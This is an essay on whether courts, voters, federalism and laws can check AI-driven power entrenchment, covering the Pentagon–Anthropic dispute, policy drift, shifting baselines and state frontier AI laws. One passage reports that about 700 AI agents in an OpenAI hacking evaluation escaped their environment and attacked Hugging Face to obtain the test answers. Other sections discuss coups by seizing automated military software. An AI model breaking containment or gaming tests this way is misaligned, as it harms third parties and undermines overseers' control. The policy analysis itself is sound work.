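AI could eventually make rulers less dependent on their citizens than oil does, because oil money pays for soldiers, while AI could replace them. Parts of Libya's army deserted Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 despite the country's oil wealth. But citizens can keep their political rights even when their government relies little on them for revenue. Oil has in some years supplied about 90% of the money that Alaska's legislature can freely spend, and Alaska is still a democracy. However, federal courts can protect Alaska's elections, and a country has no equivalent above it.

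### Weakening checks by lawful steps

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo found that military coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War. A more common danger was what she called executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time. They usually do this through legislatures, courts or referendums, so each step has some legal basis. In Turkey, 58% of voters approved constitutional changes in 2010 that gave the government more influence over the choice of judges.

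Voters could punish leaders who do this, but Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik (2020) found that few Americans would. They had about 1,700 people choose repeatedly between two hypothetical candidates, who differed in party, policies and personal background. Some candidates also held undemocratic positions, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in areas that support that party. Candidates with such a position lost about 11.7% of their vote share. In the match-ups that most resembled real elections, where the candidates' policies fit their parties, the loss fell to 3.5%, which would matter only in a close race.

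Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. The night before a 2017 special election in Montana, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare their votes with those cast on election day. Gianforte lost support mainly in politically moderate precincts, and he still won the election.

According to 80,000 Hours, democracies rarely slide all the way to dictatorship, and mature democracies almost never have coups. Poland's Law and Justice party spent eight years taking control of the courts and public broadcasting, then lost its majority in the 2023 election. The next government struggled to undo the changes, partly because presidents allied with Law and Justice could veto its laws. Voters could remove the party but not everything it had put in place, so its entrenchment was partial.

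All these cases come from states run by people. A leader who weakens the courts still needs officials to carry out the orders the courts would have blocked. AI could make those orders easier to carry out, although nobody has yet observed a government use AI to weaken the checks on its power.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can already pressure AI labs through procurement contracts. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use." According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had worked under both restrictions for some time and had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. The restrictions were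 only contractual promises, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to comply. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its model, Claude, without the restrictions. The judge pointed out that threatening to use the Act implied Anthropic was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with calling it a danger. When Anthropic refused, Hegseth went further than Trump's ban on federal use of its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

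Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27, a California judge ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and had denied it due process. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of defence work.

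Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

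Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September 10, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would follow within weeks. Even if Anthropic wins both cases, it can't make the Pentagon buy Claude again.

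### Voluntary arrangements with the White House

The government also asks labs for cooperation that no law requires. Under a 2026 executive order, it asks companies to let it preview powerful models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). While officials were still writing the framework for these reviews, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted doubts about what counted as a frontier model and whether the reviews would truly be voluntary. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

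In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump. Anthropic signed within a week of losing its appeal against the Trump administration. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the commitment calls for independent audits, internal controls on models and a board committee to review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcing it.

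Voluntary commitments do little to restrain a company that expects no harm from breaking them. They may be harder to refuse when the government is also a large customer and has shown, with Anthropic, that it will blacklist a supplier. Nobody has shown that the White House threatened anyone over the reviews or the joint commitment, but every lab deciding whether to cooperate knows about the blacklisting.

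American telephone companies faced a similar choice after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the National Security Agency sought access to customers' call records without warrants. Several large companies cooperated, which expanded the government's surveillance powers. The former head of Qwest, which refused, later claimed that the agency had withdrawn a contract in response, but he was fighting insider-trading charges at the time and never proved it. Customers sued the companies that had cooperated, but Congress gave those companies immunity in 2008.

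### A check on firms or a second route to entrenchment?

There is a reasonable case for the Pentagon's position. Voters elect the president but not the chief executive of Anthropic. A company that could decide which military operations its software supports would hold a kind of public power, and the army could not base its plans on a supplier that might change its mind.

However, "any lawful use" restricts the government only as far as the law does. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it is a department directive that a defence secretary can rewrite. Amodei argued that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. Congress could put both limits into a statute, so that neither a company nor a defence secretary could remove them alone.

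To tell a check on AI companies from a government's own entrenchment, it helps to ask whether an independent body can review how officials use the power, and whether officials are adding limits on AI or removing limits on themselves. A public safety test with a right of appeal would be a check by both criteria. The blacklisting of Anthropic fails the second because the Pentagon was trying to remove restrictions on its own conduct. Whether it meets the first is unclear, because the two courts disagree about how closely judges may review it.

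Competition limits each lab's power over the market, but it also makes a lab that refuses a government easier to replace. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Having many labs would restrain the state only if several of them refused together. There were some signs of solidarity, as employees of OpenAI and Google, technology trade groups, retired military officers and 149 former judges all filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

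### Gradual erosion and sudden seizure

A government could also escape its checks quickly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that governments, firms and public institutions can restrain one another only until one of them can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". If AI research sped up dramatically, a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. The paper also argues that in the longer run, automating state functions would reduce the number of people whose support a ruler needs to seize power. It acknowledges that the spread of AI to many actors could preserve the checks.

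Gradual automation could make a sudden seizure of power easier. A coup against a fully human army requires many people to join in or stand aside, while a coup against a heavily automated army might require only control of its software. 80,000 Hours suggests that an attacker with a strong lead in hacking could disable or take over many military systems at once. Such a lead is less likely in a slow takeoff, but a head of state would have more years to replace people with loyal machines.

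In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing that article, Hadshar leaves open whether it is better to intervene early, when events look like a gradual erosion of checks and balances, or late, when they look like a power grab. She suspects that people's ability to understand events and coordinate could pass a point of no return fairly early, which favours early action. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that power-sharing agreements and reforms of slow institutions are feasible only if they begin before AI progress accelerates.

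But early signs of erosion are easy to misread, because automating a benefits office or buying patrol drones may be an ordinary improvement. A campaign against every such project would waste effort and lose public trust. A ban on military AI that answers personally to one official is easier to define and should attract wider agreement. Limits on automation would help against both dangers. In the earlier example, with machines supplying no more than 25% of capacity, the operation would still stop if just over half of the people refused.

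### Slow automation, courts and federalism

Automating a state would take a long time. In 2025 the US tax agency was still running a core taxpayer database built in the 1960s. The armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, and replacing many of them would require budgets that Congress debates every year. In a takeoff lasting a decade, voters would have several chances to object. These constraints are weaker for intelligence work, much of which is secret and already digital. The Pentagon switched suppliers for nearly all its classified AI work in about half a year.

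Courts can act quickly when they want to. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks. The appeals court in Anthropic's Washington case was more cautious. It refused to suspend the Pentagon's label in April 2026, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military AI during an active conflict. Judges may therefore defer most to the government on military uses of AI, where automated force matters most. The EU's AI Act leaves a similar gap because it does not cover defence.

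Federalism is probably the strongest obstacle in the United States. State and local governments run elections and most of the roughly 18,000 police agencies, so a president who controlled every federal system would still need their cooperation. That protection would weaken if most police agencies bought their AI from the same two or three companies and those companies had already accepted the federal government's terms, because a president would then have far fewer people to persuade.

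## Why might gradual change fail to provoke a political response?

Courts, legislatures and voters can restrain a developer only if somebody notices a problem and thinks it worth acting on. The entrenchment argument assumes that no single step is large enough to make people do so. Social scientists have offered several reasons why people might let a long series of small changes pass. Their evidence comes from farm lobbies, oil spills, welfare programmes and the weather. None of it concerns AI, so it can suggest how people will react to a slow takeoff but can't establish it.

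### People who each lose a little rarely organize

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often do nothing about it, even when acting together would benefit all of them. His dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives the example of farmers who would gain from a tariff. A farmer who pays no dues to the farm lobby still gets the higher price, and one farmer's dues will almost never decide whether the tariff passes.

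If winning is worth B to a group of N identical members, a member who pays for the whole campaign gets back only B/N. Suppose a campaign for or against a rule worth $100 million a year costs $5 million. Any one of four companies that split the gain would pay for the campaign alone, but none of the 50 million customers who split the loss would. With these figures, a member would gain by paying alone only if the group has fewer than 20 members.

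Larger groups can organize if they have what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or penalize those who don't. Some unions make membership a condition of employment, and medical associations offer insurance and referrals. The unemployed and newcomers trying to enter an industry that a cartel controls have nothing comparable. Olson knew of no major country where most consumers belong to an organization that works mainly for consumers.

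On this theory, some opponents of AI companies should be strong, because doctors, lawyers and unionized writers were organized long before AI threatened their incomes. But they will mostly defend those incomes, and a medical association has little reason to care who tests frontier models. Gradual job losses could also weaken the opposition, because workers who lose their jobs often leave the union that could have spoken for them.

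Olson adds that even groups that can organize usually take a long time to do it. A longer takeoff gives them that time, though a handful of large firms can organize fastest.

The theory is too pessimistic in its pure form, which the political economist Elinor Ostrom notes became known as the "zero contribution thesis". In laboratory games, people typically put 40–60% of their money into a shared pot that benefits everyone in the first round. Contributions tend to fall in later rounds. If politics works similarly, starting a campaign against an entrenched company may be easier than keeping it going for years.

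### Attention moves in bursts

Governments can deal with only a few issues at once. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that governments leave most other issues to small circles of specialists from agencies, companies and legislative committees. Such a circle can keep control for decades while outsiders see the subject as technical or dull. If critics persuade people to see it differently, courts, other committees and the press become involved, and policy can change a great deal within a few years.

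Public attention can shift without a disaster, as it did with nuclear power in the United States. In the 1950s a small circle ran nuclear policy, and newspapers mostly described the technology as progress. By the early 1970s critics had recast it as a danger and taken their fight to the courts and state governments. Orders for new reactors collapsed in the middle of that decade, partly because costs rose and growth in electricity demand slowed. The accident at Three Mile Island happened later, in 1979.

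A focusing event is a sudden, visible shock, such as a disaster, that puts a problem on the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984. In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to learn when such shocks change policy. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Birkland's definition requires an event to be sudden and fairly rare, to do harm, or reveal possible harm, that falls on a particular place or group, and to become known to officials and the public at almost the same time.

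The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 fits the definition of a focusing event, and it broke a long deadlock in Congress over oil pollution law. A regulator running a few more of its tests on companies' own software each year meets none of the criteria, because the change is slow and routine, the harm is spread thinly, and officials know about it long before the public does.

DeLeo and colleagues also examined a slow crisis, counting mentions of Covid-19 and earlier outbreaks from 1995 to 2020 in *The New York Times* and the Congressional Record, the official account of debates in Congress. Covid strongly affected both, although it did not meet the definition of a focusing event because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts. For slow problems, policymakers usually rely on indicators such as case counts. If these rise fast enough, as they did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic, they can have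 much the same effect as a sudden shock.

A slow buildup of corporate power can provoke a political response before a catastrophe, but only if somebody publishes a measure of it, like the case counts published for a disease. Nobody publishes such a measure of regulators' dependence on AI companies.

Focusing events also often fail to prompt a political response. School shootings capture attention in the United States but seldom change policy, and single events tend to matter less than an accumulation of them. Even when a shock leads to a law, the law may not help. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing institutions. If criminals used AI in a devastating cyberattack, Congress might require every developer to hold an expensive security licence, which would entrench the firms that could afford one.

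### Rules that weaken while their wording stays the same

The political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004) used the term policy drift for cases where a rule stays the same but changed circumstances alter its effect. Most of the American social programmes he studied survived attempts to cut them, but families still came to bear more risk because employers cut back on health insurance and pensions and Congress did not update public programmes to fill the gap. The federal minimum wage is another example. It rose to $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and was still $7.25 in 2025, when inflation had reduced its value by about a third.

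Anyone who wants a rule to weaken through drift only needs to block updates to it. That is easier than repealing the rule, and it leaves no unpopular vote for opponents to campaign against.

AI rules seem especially likely to become outdated because the technology changes so quickly. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for any given ability to a third each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Soon after that, an equally capable model would fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ without legislators having voted to exempt it.

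The meaning of a law's wording can drift, as numbers can. Colorado's new law lets rejected applicants ask for human review where that is "commercially reasonable". If employers laid off the staff who could do these reviews, the reviews would cost more, and a court might find them reasonable less often.

Drift can also make a rule stricter. Several American laws and proposals apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and more companies will pass that level as the industry grows. So whether a rule weakens or strengthens over time depends partly on what its drafters chose to measure.

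### How people get used to change

In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly wrote that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal, and so underestimated how far they had declined. He called this a shifting baseline. Others call it the boiling frog effect, after the false story that a frog will stay in a pot of water as it slowly heats.

The best-known experiment on tolerating gradual misconduct is no longer reliable evidence. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported that 76 people, mostly students, judged other people's estimates of the money in pictured jars, which held about $10. Participants earned 4% of any estimate they approved, but the computer checked one round in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate more than 10% wrong. The estimates jumped from $10 to $14 in the eleventh round for half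 of the participants and rose to $14 by about 40 cents a round for the others. Over the last six rounds, participants reportedly approved 52% of the inflated estimates after the gradual rise and 24% after the jump.

Max Bazerman has since disowned *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*. In a February 2025 statement for Many Co-Authors, a project in which Francesca Gino's co-authors report where their data came from, he wrote that he had helped repeat one of the studies and had not confirmed the result. Gino took part in collecting the data for all four experiments, and he never had the raw data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies the misconduct. It may still be true that people tolerate misconduct that grows slowly, but the paper is no longer evidence for it.

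In a separate experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, people cheated twice as much when their chances to cheat started small and grew. The experiment tested people's own honesty, so it is better evidence of how a company's staff might gradually begin to commit misconduct than of whether outsiders would notice.

Research on the weather provides stronger evidence. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared the number of posts about the weather in each county and week with how far local temperatures had moved from their 1981–1990 average.

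Unusually cold weeks drew extra comment at first, but not in counties that had already had more than five unusually cold years in a row. This suggests that people based their idea of normal weather on the weather of two to eight years earlier. Unusual heat lost its novelty even faster, though Moore and colleagues could estimate that less precisely.

Even after five to ten years, extreme temperatures worsened the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather, so people had stopped remarking on conditions that still bothered them. This is disturbing if it carries over to politics, but people can stop tweeting about a problem without accepting it, and they can still vote on it.

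Suppose people judged institutions the same way, by comparing the present with the average over the period from two to eight years earlier. Suppose also that the share of a government's work done by one company's software rose steadily from zero to 60%.

| Time the change takes | Share at the end | Share that people would think normal | Gap they would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
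| 10 years | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 20 years | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

Shifting baselines would do little to hide a takeoff of four or five years, because much of what people remembered as normal would predate it. They would matter more in a takeoff lasting decades, which would also give courts and legislatures the most time to respond.

People can notice a dramatic event, but it may not change their beliefs. In a survey of 1,605 people, *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* found that people who had lived through more record-breaking hot days were more likely to say the heat had got worse. The records had no significant effect on whether they believed in climate change.

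The way information is presented also matters. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports a series of experiments in which 799 people saw the climate history of a town. Some saw a chart of winter temperatures, while others saw whether the lake had frozen each year, a yes-or-no fact. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two charts, as they explain in *Informing the Boiling Frog*.

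People who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw the temperature data did. The average difference was 0.4 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61% of the time. The lake group even thought the temperature had changed more. A follow-up with 398 people suggested that yes-or-no data create an illusion of a sudden shift.

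People may therefore be more alarmed by the question of whether the tax agency could still collect taxes without its AI supplier than by a rising curve of software spending. The experiments measured only what people thought of a chart, so they don't show whether people would act. Because the sudden shift is partly an illusion, critics could also use the same technique to make a harmless trend look frightening.

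### Gains that outsiders can't see

Gradual change may also fail to provoke a response because outsiders can't see it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, that the most advanced AI will exist first inside the companies that build it. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own research may gain more by keeping that model than by selling access to it. Outsiders comparing the products on sale would then conclude that the leading companies were close together, even as one pulled ahead in private.

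Stix and colleagues warn that internal use of AI could let a company accumulate power undetected, until it could disrupt democratic institutions. They acknowledge that little is publicly known about this use, so outsiders can't tell how far companies' internal systems are ahead of their public ones. The gap is probably limited, since the labs need revenue and their staff change jobs and talk.

Secrecy can also backfire on a company. If a lab released in one day what it had built in secret over two years, the public would experience slow progress as a sudden jump, which might provoke a political response that gradual releases would not.

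Existing rules may cover more of what happens inside AI companies than their wording suggests. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and concluded that "deploy" could usually cover more than a public release. The 2026 White House arrangement, in which labs let officials preview powerful models before release, seems to miss models that a lab keeps but never releases.

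### The public as a thermostat

Some of the best evidence on public opinion favours the pluralists. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared changes in US federal budgets with annual surveys on whether Americans thought the government spent too much, too little or about the right amount on defence and five social programmes. Support for more spending fell when Congress raised budgets and rose when Congress cut them.

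In Christopher Wlezien's model, R = P* − P, where P* is the level of policy people want, P is the level they have, and R is their demand for more. When policy moves away from what people want, this creates pressure to bring it back. People don't need to read budgets to respond. On the Niskanen Center podcast episode *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka explained that television and newspapers give a good signal of which way policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds, not only its best-informed members.

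Wlezien expected the public to respond to policy where it is clear and people care about it. In *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States*, Pacheco (2013) found that state residents' response to spending also depended on how prominent the issue was.

Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018) tested the thermostatic model on 66 policy areas in *Beyond the Thermostat*. It worked on issues where the two parties regularly take opposite sides, such as taxes and welfare, and failed on issues where they don't, such as national parks and space travel. They think most people infer the direction of policy from which party holds the White House.

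If AI becomes a regular party issue, public opinion can be expected to move against the president's side. Demand for regulation would rise under a president who favours the industry and fall under one who regulates it, even if the leading firms were still gaining power.

In the thermostatic model, public demand also responds to government policy, which is only part of what matters here. Suppose that, on an invented scale of strictness from 0 to 100, people want 60 and the rules deliver 50, so demand for stricter rules is 10. Drift then lowers the rules' real effect to 30. If people notice and still want 60, demand rises to 30. It stays at 10 if they see only that the law has not changed, or if they notice but come to see 40 as normal and want only that.

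Coggins and colleagues describe a third pattern that could matter more than thermostatic opinion. On some subjects, such as gay rights, people change their views outright after a social movement or a powerful series of events, and don't change back when a new party takes office. A lasting turn against AI companies would put much steadier pressure on politicians.

### The resistance that gradual scenarios leave out

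Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment wrongly treat society as passive. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose 2025 scenario describes many smaller AI harms accumulating until society collapses. In both accounts, he writes, feedback only makes the danger worse. He thinks people would also interpret what was happening to them, organize and fight back, and that AI companies' employees and other beneficiaries would then organize against those people.

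He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers broke threshing machines. Modern parallels include the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 and attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. The people AI displaces are often highly skilled, which should make them better at organizing than 19th-century farm labourers were.

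Jedlička also argues that fear of AI can change policy before AI itself changes much. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in society that people cause by expecting a technological singularity. Laws and protests prompted by forecasts of superintelligence, without any disaster, would be examples.

The history supports him only in part. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812 and sent in troops, and the Luddites lost. The Swing rioters did better, since threshing machines did not return on the old scale, according to Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé's *Captain Swing* (1969). Most people in both movements could not vote, so violence was one of the few forms of protest they had. Modern voters have easier ways to object, as they showed in 2026.

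Resistance to a technology doesn't necessarily limit the firms that own it. A ban on new data centres, for example, would leave the companies that already have them with fewer new competitors.

Jedlička presents his historical cases as illustrations, not predictions. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a government could then strengthen the existing order for decades by suppressing it. His argument gives reason to think a quiet slide into disempowerment is less likely, but it does not show that resistance would come in time or succeed.

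### What could stand in for a crisis?

If people tend to react to sudden events, legislators can try to create such events in advance by scheduling reviews, giving laws expiry dates, or agreeing on thresholds that require action.

Since 1977, a Texas commission has reviewed each state agency about every 12 years, and the agency closes unless the legislature renews it. Lawmakers have abolished several dozen agencies this way. The system makes lawmakers consider dull subjects without a scandal, but only when a review is due. If a takeoff lasted four years, any given agency would have only a one-in-three chance of being reviewed during it. Reviews also attract the people with the most at stake, so companies would probably send lawyers and few members of the public would take part.

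A law with an expiry date ends unless legislators renew it. Congress put expiry dates on some of the surveillance powers it created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2006 it made most of them permanent, and it kept renewing the other three until they lapsed in March 2020. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 after ten years, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. Expiry dates therefore suit privileges better than protections. An antitrust waiver for AI labs or a ban on state AI laws should end unless Congress renews it. If a safety rule had an expiry date, companies could end it by blocking the renewal vote.

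Thresholds agreed in advance limit officials' freedom to wait. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators let insolvent lenders stay open for years, which raised the eventual cost. In 1991 Congress required regulators to step in as a bank's capital fell past fixed levels, and generally to take the bank over within 90 days once its capital dropped to 2% of its assets. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2011 that the rule had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund in the crisis that began in 2007. A bank's capital tends to fall after the bank is already in serious trouble.

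Triggers can also become harder to reach over time. Since 1970 a US federal programme has paid extra weeks of unemployment benefit in states where the share of workers drawing benefits passes a set level. In the 1980s a smaller share of the unemployed drew benefits, and Congress tightened the trigger. Few states qualified in the recession of 1990–91.

Triggers for AI would need to measure dependence before it became irreversible. These are illustrations of what legislators could choose.

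| Trigger | Automatic step | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| An agency can handle less than 60% of its cases without its main AI supplier | It must bring in a second supplier within a year | The agency runs an easy test |
| A regulator runs more than half of its safety tests on software from companies it oversees | It receives money to hire independent testers | Companies supply the software through a firm that only looks independent |
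| A lab's internal model beats its best released model by an agreed margin | The lab reports the model to the regulator in confidence | The lab delays testing the model |

Crossing a threshold set in law turns a gradual trend into a yes-or-no event with a date, the kind of information people in the lake experiments found more striking. The threshold also doesn't shift with people's memories. However, companies would lobby over the definitions, and the leading labs already disagree about how to measure what their models can do. False alarms would also do harm, especially if the automatic step were severe. Lawmakers would be more likely to cancel a trigger that shut down a popular service than one that required a public hearing and a second supplier.

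Legislators can pass a trigger most easily while every company is far from it, because nobody knows whom it will bind. If a rule takes effect when the share of cases an agency can handle without its supplier falls to 60%, the supplier has little reason to fight it while that share is 90%. At 62% the supplier would have a strong reason, and the agency might take its side to avoid the cost of switching.

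## Which checks on AI developers have grown stronger?

Voters, state governments, AI company employees, regulators and courts all put more pressure on AI developers in 2026 than in 2025. Pressure doesn't always restrain developers, so each group is best judged by whether it could stop a leading developer from doing what the developer wants, and whether it has.

### Voters and data centres

On November 3, 2026, communities in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, and 40 of the votes went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Five Ohio communities banned data centres outright and four banned any that use more than 25 megawatts of power, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). One Wisconsin community will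 require a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the measures in Illinois and one in New Jersey only advised local officials.

Voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, went furthest. They approved a ban and removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

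The largest effect came before election day. On September 21 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, whose opponent blamed him for the speed of the build-out, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits. He still lost the election, but pressure from voters had led him to stop projects that companies wanted to start, at least for a while. Stanciuc also reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. Some of that capacity would move elsewhere, so the estimate is an upper limit on what the industry might lose.

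Ballot measures can block new data centers, but they don't regulate how companies use the ones they already have. Even the 25-megawatt limit allows enough power for large training runs. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a 25-megawatt site could power almost 18,000 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, those chips would finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over five months. California's law on frontier AI applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

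Voters' motives were also mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the pace of construction. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The second question combined AI with data centres, so the poll doesn't show how many of the 56% were thinking about AI models and how many about their power bills.

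AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), which is better evidence about AI itself, found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% think it is developing too slowly. But no ballot offered voters a choice about the speed of development. They can affect it only through legislators, and Congress has not passed a law on frontier models.

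### State laws on frontier models

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks (those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage). When they release a new model, they must summarize their risk assessments and describe what outside evaluators did. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days (WilmerHale, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)*, 2025).

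The companies decide what goes into the framework. California Assembly staff noted that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. The bill can still restrain a company, because it makes breaking the company's own published promises illegal. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken such a promise when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it had complied. Such disputes depend on how the company worded its framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the next one vague.

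SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it, which *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes to lobbying by the technology industry. The changes below come from the California Legislature's analyses.

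| Provision | Earlier draft of SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Some kinds of critical safety incident | Counted even without harm | Count only if harm results |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |
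| Local rules on frontier models | Allowed | Preempted |

At its early 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes. The last row also gives the reason Californian cities can at most block buildings with a ballot measure.

The incident rule was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. About 700 AI agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for roughly two and a half days to try to get the answers to the hacking test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that they reached five customer datasets.

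At a hearing on August 10, a state emergency official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it "far from clear" that similar laws in New York and Illinois would have required a report. California's law probably didn't require one largely because some incidents that cause no harm were dropped from its reporting rules. A developer could lose control of hundreds of agents without having to tell the state, as long as nobody got hurt.

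New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, shortening the reporting deadline to 72 hours and raising the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. Illinois requires an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies, ABC News reported. The auditor has no say over whether those policies are adequate. In 2026, California passed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a state-recognized system of independent AI auditors, following Connecticut and Virginia (WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

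None of the three frontier laws lets a state block a model. Their defenders see them as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, describes a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in useless rules and waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. That works only if the state learns of the important incidents, and the guide recommends changes so that it does.

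The guide also shows how few people understand the subject well enough to advise on it. Since working on it, one of its 13 writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

### Employees

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, the heads of several leading labs backed a slowdown. The letter may have made that easier, but they could also have been responding to the summer's incidents or to rivals.

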